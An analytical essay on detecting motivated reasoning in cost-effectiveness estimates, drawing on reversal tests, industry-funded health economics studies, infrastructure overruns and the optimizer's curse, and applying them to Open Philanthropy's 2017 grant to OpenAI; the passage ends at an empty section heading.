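*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Its example is a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence, which many people think would have bad consequences overall. The test is to ask these people whether lowering intelligence would be good, and Bostrom and Ord expect nearly all of them to say no. Someone who gives both answers must think the present level is a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if today's level were one. Anyone who believes it is should explain why, and if they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

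A columnist who opposes spending more public money on AI safety research could face the same question: if spending less would also be a mistake, why is this year's budget the right one?

There may be a good reason to keep things as they are. Natural selection has probably brought the size of the human heart close to the best size for the body. The United States might be right to keep its system of measurement, even if the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord devised a second test, the Double Reversal Test, to deal with switching costs. Suppose a poison in the water will lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its old level. Hardly anyone would add more poison to stop that. If it is good to let intelligence rise then,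 despite the adjustments people will have to make, the need for those adjustments can't be a decisive objection to raising it today.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord missed another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less decisive for large changes, since a wide range of parameter values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. This limits its use in disputes about AI, where the choice is often between building a system and not building it, with no option of a small change in either direction.

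Another reversal test keeps the reasoning the same but changes who benefits from the conclusion. For example, an investor might dismiss a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe by 2040, saying that nobody can see that far ahead, then quote a forecast that AI will double economic output by 2040. The test is whether the investor would have accepted the economic forecast if it had been bad for business.

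The investor might reply that economists have long records of growth and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, which would be a relevant difference. Changing the beneficiary often changes some facts too. Asking the same person about both versions can also hide the bias, as it did with the students who judged both trolley stories and mostly repeated their first answer. It is better to ask about the unwelcome version first, or to give the two versions to different people.

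### Break-even

In the shaded version of the grant calculation, the expected benefit would disappear if the 13% chance of helping fell to 6.8%, or if the 23% chance of harm rose to 44%. If all four inputs moved against the grant together, each would need to change by a factor of only 1.18. A reviewer should therefore calculate the break-even value of each input alone, and then how far all of them would have to move together to eliminate the benefit.

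The next step is to ask who chose the inputs with the narrowest margins, and on what basis. If outsiders supplied three of the estimates and the grant's sponsor supplied the 13%, the 13% is the first to check. A figure is most suspicious when its only support is the word of someone who wants the grant and it is just barely on the favourable side of break-even.

When honest people face close decisions, their estimates will also lie near break-even. The person with the strongest interest in a grant may also know the company best, so replacing their figure with an outsider's could make the estimate worse.

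Some arguments about AI reach the same conclusion at any believable probability of success. If a project's benefits include trillions of future lives, even a one-in-a-million chance of success seems to justify its budget. The conclusion then depends on whether to count those lives and whether the project could make things worse. A reviewer who varies only the chance of success will find the argument extremely robust without having tested either of those assumptions.

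### Cost

Unwelcome conclusions are more informative than welcome ones. On the earlier figures, a motivated reasoner reaches an unwelcome conclusion 10% of the time and someone without the motive reaches it 50% of the time, so the odds shift by 5 to 1 against motivated reasoning. Acting on an unwelcome conclusion is better evidence than announcing it. If an academic who says that nobody should help AI companies turns down $400,000 of consulting work from one, the money probably isn't driving the argument. We don't have that evidence about an academic who has never had such an offer.

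Motivated reasoners are usually sincere, so a sacrifice that shows someone is sincere does not rule out motivated reasoning. The person may also gain something they value more than what they gave up. A development economist who moves into AI policy loses years of experience and perhaps the admiration of strangers, but may gain standing among effective altruists. Having given up so much, the economist also has a new reason to keep believing the move was right.

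Failing to act on an argument doesn't prove much, because people often fall short of what they believe. A doctor who smokes may still be right that smoking is harmful. In an essay about suspicious career choices, Lewis admitted to being fairly confident that staying in medicine "doesn't really track the merits", but this doesn't weaken the essay's argument.

### Counting errors that lean the same way

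Several weak signs of motivated reasoning can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a reviewer finds five errors in a calculation, all favouring the author's preferred answer. If each error has a 90% chance of leaning that way under motivated reasoning and a 50% chance otherwise, and the errors are independent, together they multiply the odds of motivated reasoning by 1.8⁵, or about 19. A reviewer who began by thinking motivated reasoning was 20% likely should now think it 83% likely. If one of the five errors leans the other way, the odds only roughly double, so leaving that error out of the review would greatly overstate the evidence.

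Real errors are rarely independent. An analyst who expects advanced AI too soon may, for that reason alone, overestimate the danger, underestimate the time left for research and overestimate the value of acting now. If all five errors had a single cause, they would count as one error, and the shift would be back to 1.8.

Even a modest chance that the errors share a cause makes a large difference. Suppose that in one honest analysis out of five, something like general optimism about technology pushes all five errors the same way, and that half the time this direction favours the author. All five errors would then favour the author in 12.5% of honest analyses, compared with about 3% if the errors were independent. The shift falls from 19:1 to less than 5:1.

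A reviewer can also make errors look one-sided by searching or reporting selectively. In a long calculation with thirty honest errors, about fifteen will favour the author's conclusion, and a hostile reviewer can publish only five of those. The count is evidence of bias only if the reviewer looked equally hard for errors in both directions and reported all of them.

The same caution applies to the six tests. An engineer who decides, after taking a job, that the job is best for the world will fail both the convergence and timing tests, largely because of the same facts, so multiplying the two results would count those facts twice.

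### Whether a belief's origin counts against it

All of this concerns how someone reached a conclusion. Even if Eleanor were certain that Oliver is biased, the opera could still be the best thing for human welfare. Oliver, as Lewis puts it, "could be biased and right." Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to treat a belief's origin as proof that the belief is false.

The origin of a belief can still matter, because some origins are also reasons. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps to cause and to justify the belief. Similarly, an engineer who works at an AI company could believe it is careful because her salary depends on the belief, or because she has watched the company delay a product to fix a fault. Someone who complains that she only believes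 it "because she works there" is assuming that the salary explains her belief.

If someone is biased, other people have a reason to trust their claims less. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) considers how one could justifiably conclude that an opponent is biased. Ballantyne rejects inferring bias merely from the belief that one is right and that a clever, well-informed opponent disagrees, because anyone could use that reasoning to dismiss any opponent, including one who knows more than they do. Another way is to cite evidence so strong that no unbiased person could resist it, as with members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the Earth from space. Few disputed questions about AI have evidence that strong.

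It is better to start from something known to distort judgement. Ballantyne takes an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, and Christensen considers that independence essential. But Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students, you may no longer have good reason to think him biased. Likewise, a critic who points to an executive's shares should ask whether anything counteracts their influence, such as a reviewer who can overrule the executive. Ballantyne concludes that people are justified less often than they would like in dismissing opponents as biased.

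It is harder to know what to do when you learn that your own belief has a suspicious origin. Suppose you discover that something like a coin flip in your head decided how you read the evidence. Christensen and others think you should become less confident even if you happened to read it correctly, because otherwise you would be relying on the judgement that is in doubt. White and other philosophers argue against this view. They can reply that if the evidence does support the belief, learning about the coin flip doesn't make that evidence weaker.

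Christensen's side seems stronger where the evidence consists mostly of judgement, as it does in expected-value arguments about AI. Anyone can check the grant calculation's multiplication, 0.13 × 2.6 = 0.338, whatever its author's motives. But a reader has to take the 13% largely on trust, and so has reason to give it less weight if there is good independent reason to think the analyst would have said 13% whatever the truth was. Giving it no weight would return the reader to their earlier estimate. If that was 10%, they would need further evidence to go down to 7%.

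## Cost-effectiveness estimates made by interested parties

A reader can't check one analyst's 13%, but comparing several hundred such estimates can reveal bias. If people with something to gain consistently get more favorable results than everyone else, their estimates are biased upward, even when each one looks reasonable alone. Peer reviewers who saw only the consultant's analysis of a medical device missed its slant, but medicine has enough such analyses to compare.

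### Studies funded by drug companies

Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. To judge a new treatment, economists divide its extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings. A drug that costs $30,000 more than the old one and gives the patient 1.5 more QALYs has a ratio of $20,000 per QALY. Lower ratios mean better value, and American analysts have often used $50,000 per QALY as the cut-off.

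In *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies*, Bell, Urbach and colleagues (2006) collected 494 studies published up to 2001, which reported 1,433 cost-effectiveness ratios. The median ratio was $13,083 in industry-funded studies and $27,400 in studies with other known funders. They also compared how often each group's ratios fell below three possible cut-offs.

| Cut-off per QALY | Share of all ratios below it | Adjusted odds ratio, industry against other funders (95% interval) |
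|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50% | 2.1 (1.3 to 3.3) |
| $50,000 | 68% | 3.2 (1.8 to 5.7) |
| $100,000 | 79% | 3.3 (1.6 to 6.8) |

The adjustment accounts for other differences between the studies, such as their location and the quality of their methods. If 60% of the cost-effectiveness ratios from other funders fell below $50,000, the odds would be 1.5 to 1. An odds ratio of 3.2 would raise those odds to 4.8 to 1, so about 83% of comparable industry-funded ratios would fall below $50,000.

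This doesn't show that anyone skewed an estimate. A company may drop a product that looks like poor value before it reaches the market, pay for studies only of products it expects to do well, or leave disappointing results unpublished. The adjustment can't correct for any of these choices. A third of the studies had no named funder, and if companies paid for some of those, the true gap could be wider or narrower than the measured one.

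Bell and colleagues also noticed relatively few ratios between $50,000 and $100,000. There were 155, or 31 for every $10,000, compared with 262 between $20,000 and $50,000, or about 87 for every $10,000. They suggested that some analysts might be building models to come in under the cut-off, but I'd expect the same counts even if no analysts were doing this.

Costs normally thin out like this, since they tend to include many small values and a few huge ones. Aiming for the cut-off would produce a pile of results just under $50,000 and a gap just above it, but these ranges are too wide to show either.

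The gap between studies with and without industry funding has lasted. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018* examines a sample of 19,946 cost-effectiveness ratios from studies published in those years. Among studies that counted healthcare costs, the median ratio was $18,000 with drug or device company funding and $31,000 without it. Among studies that counted costs to society as a whole, the medians were $27,000 with that funding and $36,000 without it.

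Comparing studies of one type of drug removes some of the differences between products. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. Every company-funded study concluded that the statin in question was good value compared with the alternatives, including competing statins. Two rival drugs can't each be better value than the other for the same patients at the same prices, but studies often use different patients and prices.

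The best comparison is between two parties' estimates of the value of the same treatment. Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to fund, receives estimates from manufacturers and also commissions one from a university group. Miners, Garau and Fidan (2005), in *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, looked at the first 62 appraisals and could compare the two sides' figures in 27 of them. Using one pair of estimates from each, the manufacturer's ratio was lower in 21 cases, the same in two and higher in four. In the wider set of 54 pairs, it was lower in 25, the same in 29 and higher in none. These counts are inconsistent, because the wider set should include the four higher figures, but in both sets the manufacturer's ratio was lower far more often than it was higher.

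A company's choice of which drugs to study can't explain why the manufacturers' estimates were more favorable, because the university groups assessed the same drugs. Motivated reasoning may not explain it either. A manufacturer writing to NICE is arguing a case and may know that its figure is generous. The university groups could also be too pessimistic, and no one found out afterwards what a QALY from each drug actually cost.

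### Roads, railways and dams

The actual costs of public works eventually become known. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, gathered records of 2,062 projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They compared the costs and benefits planners expected when they decided to build with the actual construction costs and first-year benefits. They could compare both costs and benefits for only 327 projects, but the results were similar when they used those alone.

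Roads cost 24% more than planned on average. Railways cost 40% more and attracted 34% fewer passengers. Dams had the largest cost overrun, at 96% in the paper's table but 85% in its text. Planners did not, on average, overestimate costs or underestimate benefits for any of the eight types of project. Some projects still came out well. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, brought 90% more benefit than planned, although it cost 45% more. But in four projects out of five, extra benefits didn't make up for extra costs.

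Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that forecasters typically overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. The lower end of that range looks too high. Roads make up more than half of the cost sample, and dividing their average ratio of actual to forecast costs (1.24) by their average ratio of actual to forecast benefits (0.96) gives an overestimate of about 29%. The same calculation gives less than 50% for bridges, buildings and power plants. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but forecasts for the most common types of project were probably much less misleading than the published range suggests.

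Flyvbjerg and Bester attribute the skew in project estimates to optimism and deliberate misrepresentation, arguing that honest errors would cancel out while biases compound. But honest errors cancel only across all the projects that planners considered, and the records cover only those that were built. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that this selection could skew the recorded estimates even if every estimate was honest.

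### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse*, an online explainer, quotes their simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and each is estimated separately, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is, on average, 0.85 too high, because the option that looks best is usually the one with the largest upward error.

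The problem grows with the number of options. The best-looking of ten equally good options appears about 1.54 standard deviations better than it is, and the best-looking of a hundred about 2.5. The problem shrinks when the options really differ, because a much better option will usually look best even without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the figures for expected disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse* after finding a mistake in their simulation, but this pattern remained.

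Their remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it. In the simplest case, where the options come from one bell-shaped distribution and the errors are also bell-shaped,

corrected estimate = average + (V ÷ (V + N)) × (first estimate − average),

where V is the variance of the options' true values and N is the variance of the errors. If the options are all equally good, V is zero and the estimates carry no information about which to choose. If V and N are both one, every estimate should move halfway to the average. The best-looking of ten options will then appear about 2.18 above average and really be about 1.09 above it. The person who chose it will be disappointed, but was still right to choose it.

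Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, tested whether the curse could account for results like Flyvbjerg's. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in a Swedish investment plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. Then they added random, unbiased errors and had a computer choose the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. With errors of about 30%, the forecasts for the chosen projects understated costs and overstated benefits by about 15% each, and with errors of about 50%, by around 30%. Average cost overruns in 21 earlier studies had ranged from zero to 50%, so honest forecasting could produce overruns of the size those studies found.

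The simulation shows only that selection could be enough to explain the forecast errors. Eliasson and Fosgerau say so, and add that there is also substantial evidence of deliberate deception. Their result depends on forecasts having some influence on which projects go ahead, and studies disagree about how much benefit estimates affect those decisions.

The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate counts as the forecast. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from the time they entered the national plan. Estimated costs rose by an average of 28% for projects that moved from early to late planning, but final costs were only about 7% above the estimate at the go-ahead. Most of the increase came from a minority of projects. Governments rarely cancelled a project once it was in the plan, so the choice to build it had usually been made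 long before the go-ahead. Eliasson argues that this gives a project's supporters a reason to understate its cost early on. Honest early estimates that happened to be too low would produce the same rise.

Both sides of this dispute have a stake in it, though that doesn't show who is right. Flyvbjerg helped develop a forecast-correction method that the UK and Denmark have made mandatory, and Eliasson works partly for the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans the projects.

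### Effective altruists' estimates of their own work

Zhang's 2021 critique asked whether effective altruists' estimates are biased in the way drug companies' estimates are. Zhang predicted that if motivated reasoning is common, critics who look for errors should find that most of them favour the organisation's preferred answer, and more careful reanalysis should usually lower an estimate of impact. Zhang then looked for cases.

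80,000 Hours advises people on careers. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the movement's work, followed up with people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had listed among its top successes in 2018. When the analyst asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, some gave it a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. 80,000 Hours reported this itself, which an organisation trying to protect its figures would have had reason to avoid.

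In 2015, Giving What We Can estimated what its members' pledges to donate were worth. It discounted future donations by 3.5% a year, while other effective altruist organisations were using rates of 10% to 20%. For someone who gives the same amount every year, with a 5% chance of stopping each year, raising the discount rate from 3.5% to 15% roughly halves the estimated value of their donations. Zhang thought Giving What We Can's 5% estimate was also too optimistic.

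Zhang also objected that Giving What We Can's calculation had allowed for people who would have given anyway and for people who dropped out, but not for the likelihood that those persuaded by the pledge would drop out faster. Suppose 100 people sign the pledge, 60 of whom would have given the money anyway. If five people drop out in the first year, the overall dropout rate is 5%. But if all five are among the 40 whom the pledge persuaded, the rate that matters for counterfactual impact is 12.5%.

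Animal Charity Evaluators recommends charities that help animals. A 2018 critique of its calculations found far more errors that made charities look better than errors that made them look worse. Zhang thought motivated reasoning was a very plausible explanation, but added that the organisation might have improved since.

The last case was the closest to work on existential risk. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and had published an estimate of its own cost-effectiveness. An unconnected reviewer got noticeably lower figures. The reviewer told Zhang in reply that the review had been shallow and had still found a large impact. The reviewer thought, and Zhang agreed, that ALLFED was unusually transparent, was not unusually bad, and had attracted criticism because it had published a number.

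These cases fit both predictions, but Zhang looked for cases that did, and called the argument "half-baked at best". Zhang claimed only that the evidence was what one would expect if motivated reasoning were common. To apply Bayes' theorem, one also needs to know how likely the same evidence would be if motivated reasoning were rare.

Even an honest estimate may be fairly likely to fall when reanalysed and to contain errors that mostly favour its author, because the optimizer's curse predicts both. Suppose ten equally good charities each publish an honest estimate, and critics examine the one with the best figure. On average, a careful reanalysis will lower that figure by 1.54 standard deviations. If each estimate contains eight independent errors of similar size, an average of about 5.7 of the winner's eight will be in its favour, compared with four in an estimate chosen at random. Five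 errors that all favour the author would then be much weaker evidence of motivated reasoning. With the earlier assumption that 90% of a motivated reasoner's errors lean the preferred way, they would shift the odds by about 4 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

Zhang wrote that organisations rarely, if ever, concluded from their internal calculations that their work wasn't worth the money. Some effective altruists objected that this didn't match their experience. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that whenever they investigated an AI project for its effects on the far future, they found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. They had ended up funding almost nothing except ways to build knowledge and train people. Another reader pointed to the Center for Applied Rationality, which had dropped much of its early curriculum after deciding that it had little effect.

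Zhang thought that Open Philanthropy probably did better than most, partly because its staff had less pride invested in any one project. But its calculations were largely unpublished, so outsiders couldn't test that claim the way they had tested ALLFED's estimate. A funder that trains people for AI work also still needs a reason to think those people will choose better projects than the ones it turned down.

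A year later, Zhang had doubts about the post. It had treated effective altruists as a single group, when a small core made the most important decisions and had produced few, if any, of the analyses the post criticised. It had also looked only at people's actions, when the movement's bigger mistakes might be omissions. Zhang knew of no decision that had improved because of the post and thought it had probably wasted people's time. A reader disagreed, pointing out that eleven other posts on the forum had cited it. These doubts don't change the evidence from the four cases, but the first limits how far anyone can generalise from them.

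Zhang found little to examine in AI safety. A commenter who knew the field listed several attempts to model when advanced AI might arrive or how a race to build it might go, and said that none was a cost-effectiveness analysis. The commenter thought there was a good reason for this, since even a model of one person's choice of job would have to put a value on research, communication, freedom and career flexibility, mostly by guesswork. The commenter offered to bet at 100 to 1 that Zhang couldn't build a good one in 1,000 hours. Zhang replied that the alternatives to explicit models deserved even more suspicion. Whoever is right, without such analyses nobody can check whether their errors tend to lean in one direction.

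### Data that could separate bias from selection

The most useful records for detecting inflated estimates would be the estimates for projects that weren't funded. Suppose ten people each propose an equally good AI safety project and estimate its value, and a funder picks the project with the highest estimate. An independent team then re-estimates all ten. If the original estimates were honest, the winner's will fall by an average of 1.54 standard deviations and the other nine will rise by an average of 0.17, so the overall average won't change. If every proposer had inflated their estimate by half a standard deviation, the winner's would fall by an average of 2.04 and the others would also fall, by an average of 0.33. If the funder publishes only successful applications, readers can't tell whether the winner's estimate fell because proposers inflated their estimates or only because the funder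 picked the highest one.

This comparison could still mislead. People tend to write proposals for ideas that already looked good to them, so the ten may come from a hundred ideas and have been chosen partly because luck made them look better than they were. The estimates for the losing proposals would then also be too high, even if nobody had skewed them.

A funder could avoid that problem by having two people estimate the value of the same project, one who would benefit from the grant and one who wouldn't, as NICE does with drugs. The funder would have to choose the projects before seeing either estimate, so that the optimizer's curse couldn't make one group's figures consistently higher than the other's. Inside knowledge or deliberate exaggeration still could. Randomly assigning who has a stake, as the bargaining experimenters did, would rule out inside knowledge as the cause, but it would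 miss the pride and loyalty that build up over years of real work.

Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that needs data only on completed projects. If selection alone explains the overestimates, they should be smallest for the projects that turn out best, at least when the errors are additive. But promoters of a weak project have to exaggerate more to get it approved, so motivated reasoning or deceit could produce the same pattern.

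All of these tests would be more convincing with a record of what the projects achieved. GiveWell recommends charities largely in global health, and its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* acknowledges that GiveWell doesn't know whether its adjustments for the optimizer's curse are right. To find out, it would have to compare its estimates with true values, which it usually can't observe. A funder trying to prevent an AI catastrophe is in an even worse position. It has reason to mark down the best-looking proposal whichever explanation is correct, but marking down every proposal by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. To decide whether a project with a well-paid advocate should drop below its rivals, the funder needs to know how much more biased that advocate's estimates are than the rivals' estimates.

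## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit with a few dozen staff. This was far more than the foundation had recommended for any other group working on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join its board. Two of the foundation's advisers on AI worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. The foundation disclosed these ties when it published its reasons for the grant.

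### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but it based its case for the grant on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to oversee safety and governance with another board member. He expected to argue for research on aligning AI with human goals, for analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research.

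Written as a sum, the argument is a chain of four links, with any harm subtracted at the end:

expected reduction in risk = P(AI arrives early) × P(OpenAI matters, if AI arrives early) × P(involvement changes OpenAI's conduct, if OpenAI matters) × (reduction in risk from that change) − expected harm.

| Link | Open Philanthropy's claim | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives early | AI that transforms society could come within 20 years, or sooner | None |
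| OpenAI matters | It would have far more influence than groups working only on risk | "Fairly likely" |
| Involvement changes its conduct | A partnership would give the foundation a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance | None |
| The change lowers risk | More people would work on safety, inside OpenAI and elsewhere | None |

The foundation added that it was willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact, and that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its full thinking about the grant's size. Its staff may therefore have had estimates they didn't publish.

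Some of the expected benefits didn't depend on the third link. The foundation also hoped to understand AI research better, meet leading researchers and make safety a more respectable career. It could have gained all of that even if OpenAI had ignored Karnofsky.

Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant left out the final term, the harm the grant itself might do, though several kinds of harm were possible. The money could speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe. Support from a foundation known for worrying about AI could attract staff who would otherwise have stayed away. OpenAI could also stop being a non-profit. In the invented grant calculation, leaving out such harms was enough to reverse the result.

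### Whether the money sped up AI

The $30 million grant was a large sum for OpenAI in 2017. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that the non-profit received just under $45 million from Musk, one of its co-founders, and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was roughly a fifth of the total.

Musk later sued OpenAI over its departure from its founding mission, and the case went to trial in 2026. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (The Verge, 2026) lists the exhibits, which include tax returns showing revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a July 2017 message from co-founder Ilya Sutskever about expanding OpenAI's stock of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000. Sutskever expected this to cost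 $12 million up front and $5–6 million to run over the next year. One year of the grant would have covered more than half of the total.

The grant's counterfactual impact on OpenAI's progress could still be small. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy was set up to help give away, has said there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started without the grant. He thought that, most likely, either OpenAI would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company sooner, or its other donors would have given more. Moskovitz had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, so he was well informed, but he was assessing his own side's decision.

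A critic replied that frontier research is partly luck, and that money buys more attempts. If each attempt cost $1 million and had a 1% chance of a breakthrough, the roughly $105 million that OpenAI raised from other donors would give it a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough, and the extra $30 million would raise that to 74%. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. As a board member of Vicarious, an AI company that Open Philanthropy had named as another possible partner, he had watched many funding rounds and seen investors put in money based on a good story and modest progress. If he is right, OpenAI could have replaced the $30 million before running short of money.

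The record partly supports each side. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing, which makes $30 million look minor. But the exhibits show that by late August 2017, Musk's money manager had withheld Musk's usual quarterly donation of $5 million and that Musk told him to continue, so other donors were less dependable than they would have looked in March.

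Nobody knows how much the grant sped up AI, so it helps to calculate how much speedup would have outweighed its benefit. Suppose that, if AI arrives early, OpenAI has a 60% chance of mattering, Karnofsky then has a 10% chance of changing its conduct, and that change would cut existential risk by 1 percentage point. The expected benefit is a 0.06-point reduction in risk. If each year of lost preparation adds 1 point of risk, the grant breaks even when it brings AI forward by 0.06 years, or 22 days. If Karnofsky's chance is only 3%, it breaks even at about a week.

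These inputs are invented, but with almost any similar set, the grant's cost matters much less than its possible harm. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, a benefit of 0.06 percentage points in that case is worth 0.012 points overall, or about 960,000 lives in expectation, at $31 each. The grant would still look cheap if the benefit were a hundred times smaller, but accelerating AI by a few weeks would make the grant harmful.

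The grant could also have sped up AI by encouraging people to work at OpenAI. One defender of the grant thought that the money hardly mattered compared with the work of effective altruists who took jobs there, and guessed that they had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. If the foundation's endorsement caused even an eighth of the lower figure, that alone would use up the 22 days. The defender didn't think the grant was the reason most of these people were at OpenAI, and guessed that their presence had done more good than harm.

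### Personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties bear directly on the second link, because the foundation had relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the organisations that best fitted its criteria. It didn't say how much of that advice came from Amodei and Christiano, or name anyone without ties to OpenAI who had examined it. It did consult other AI labs and safety organisations before recommending the grant.

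The convergence test is to ask how surprising it is that the best grant for reducing AI risk went to an organisation where Karnofsky's housemates worked. It isn't very surprising given the foundation's criteria. The foundation wanted to work closely with a company or non-profit that was trying to build transformative AI, was at the front of the field and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified, and DeepMind belonged to Google, which had little need for a $10 million donation.

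The choice of criteria deserves more suspicion. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a partnership. It said a close relationship would help it react to many possible futures, while a particular line of research might suit only one. That is a real reason for a partnership, but it doesn't show that the partnership needed $30 million. Moskovitz recalled that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, wasn't selling a board seat to close a deal and would have been relaxed about a refusal. A smaller grant might have bought the same seat. Critics have pointed to other uses for the money, such as about a decade of funding for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on alignment.

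The foundation also counted almost everything about its relationship with OpenAI in the grant's favour. It saw both shared values and different starting assumptions as advantages, and it expected existing friendships between the two staffs to help communication. A funder can sensibly want a partner with the same goals and different beliefs, but it is hard to think of a finding about the relationship that would have counted against the grant.

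The timing test is inconclusive. Karnofsky said in 2014 that he saw no path he felt good about for doing good in the far future. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he attributed his change of mind mostly to having thought about AI for longer, and partly to AI's progress. Open Philanthropy didn't say when the friendships or the engagement began. Even if they came first, people who worry about AI tend to meet each other, so the belief could have led to the ties.

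When OpenAI launched, Open Philanthropy disagreed with its emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by March 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. The foundation said that OpenAI's recent statements had moved closer to its own view. It would be suspicious if the foundation had instead come round to its friends' opinion, but the court emails fit its account. In March 2016, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that it might be better in the long term not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

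Five months after announcing the grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such ties by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that its thinking about what information was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. The foundation kept a few because they had already come up in public or were important to understanding a grant, and those about OpenAI are still there. Staff who investigate grants must still report relevant relationships internally, and the people who approve grants consider them before deciding. The foundation argues that it would miss some of its best opportunities if it refused every grant involving a personal connection.

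### What the board seat changed

Open Philanthropy wrote down three follow-up questions in advance: whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities "and/or changes in our thinking", whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups, and how closely the foundation and OpenAI's leaders agreed about AI risk.

These questions had no thresholds and would have been hard to fail. The foundation could pass the first by changing its own mind, with no effect on OpenAI. OpenAI plainly passed the second, but it would also have passed if the grant had helped it build powerful AI sooner, as critics fear.

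The conditions for renewal were a little stricter. OpenAI had to look like a significant positive force for reducing risk, or Open Philanthropy's involvement had to be helping it become one. The second condition implies that OpenAI might not have been a positive force yet. Open Philanthropy came no closer than this to admitting a possible harm in its published case for the grant.

The foundation planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years if it was considering renewal. Its page about the grant contains no findings from any of these reviews, but the foundation had not said it would publish them.

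Moskovitz said later that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz gave no example of a decision that had changed as a result. He was unsure what he could legally share, and noted that it is hard to tell what effect any one board member has had.

The trial records contain one possible example. In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing with Musk about turning the organization into a for-profit company. Musk's aide Shivon Zilis told him that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman had suggested $100 million, but Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed to anything.

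If the report is accurate, Karnofsky was willing to use money to oppose what his friends' employer was planning. That would be some evidence for the third link and against simple loyalty. But Musk heard it third-hand, and Altman, who had just told Musk that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, had a reason to make it sound affordable. OpenAI dropped the plan that month, after Brockman and Sutskever objected to the control it would give Musk. That dispute explains the decision even if Karnofsky had no influence on it. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit company with a cap on investors' returns, under the non-profit's control.

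The exhibits also show that Altman suggested Moskovitz to Musk in June 2015 as one of five people who might govern the planned lab. They don't show that anyone asked Moskovitz, so the suggestion adds little to the disclosed ties. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported the result of the trial in May, but the jury was deciding Musk's legal claims, so its verdict has no bearing on whether the grant did good.

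### Outcome, argument and motive

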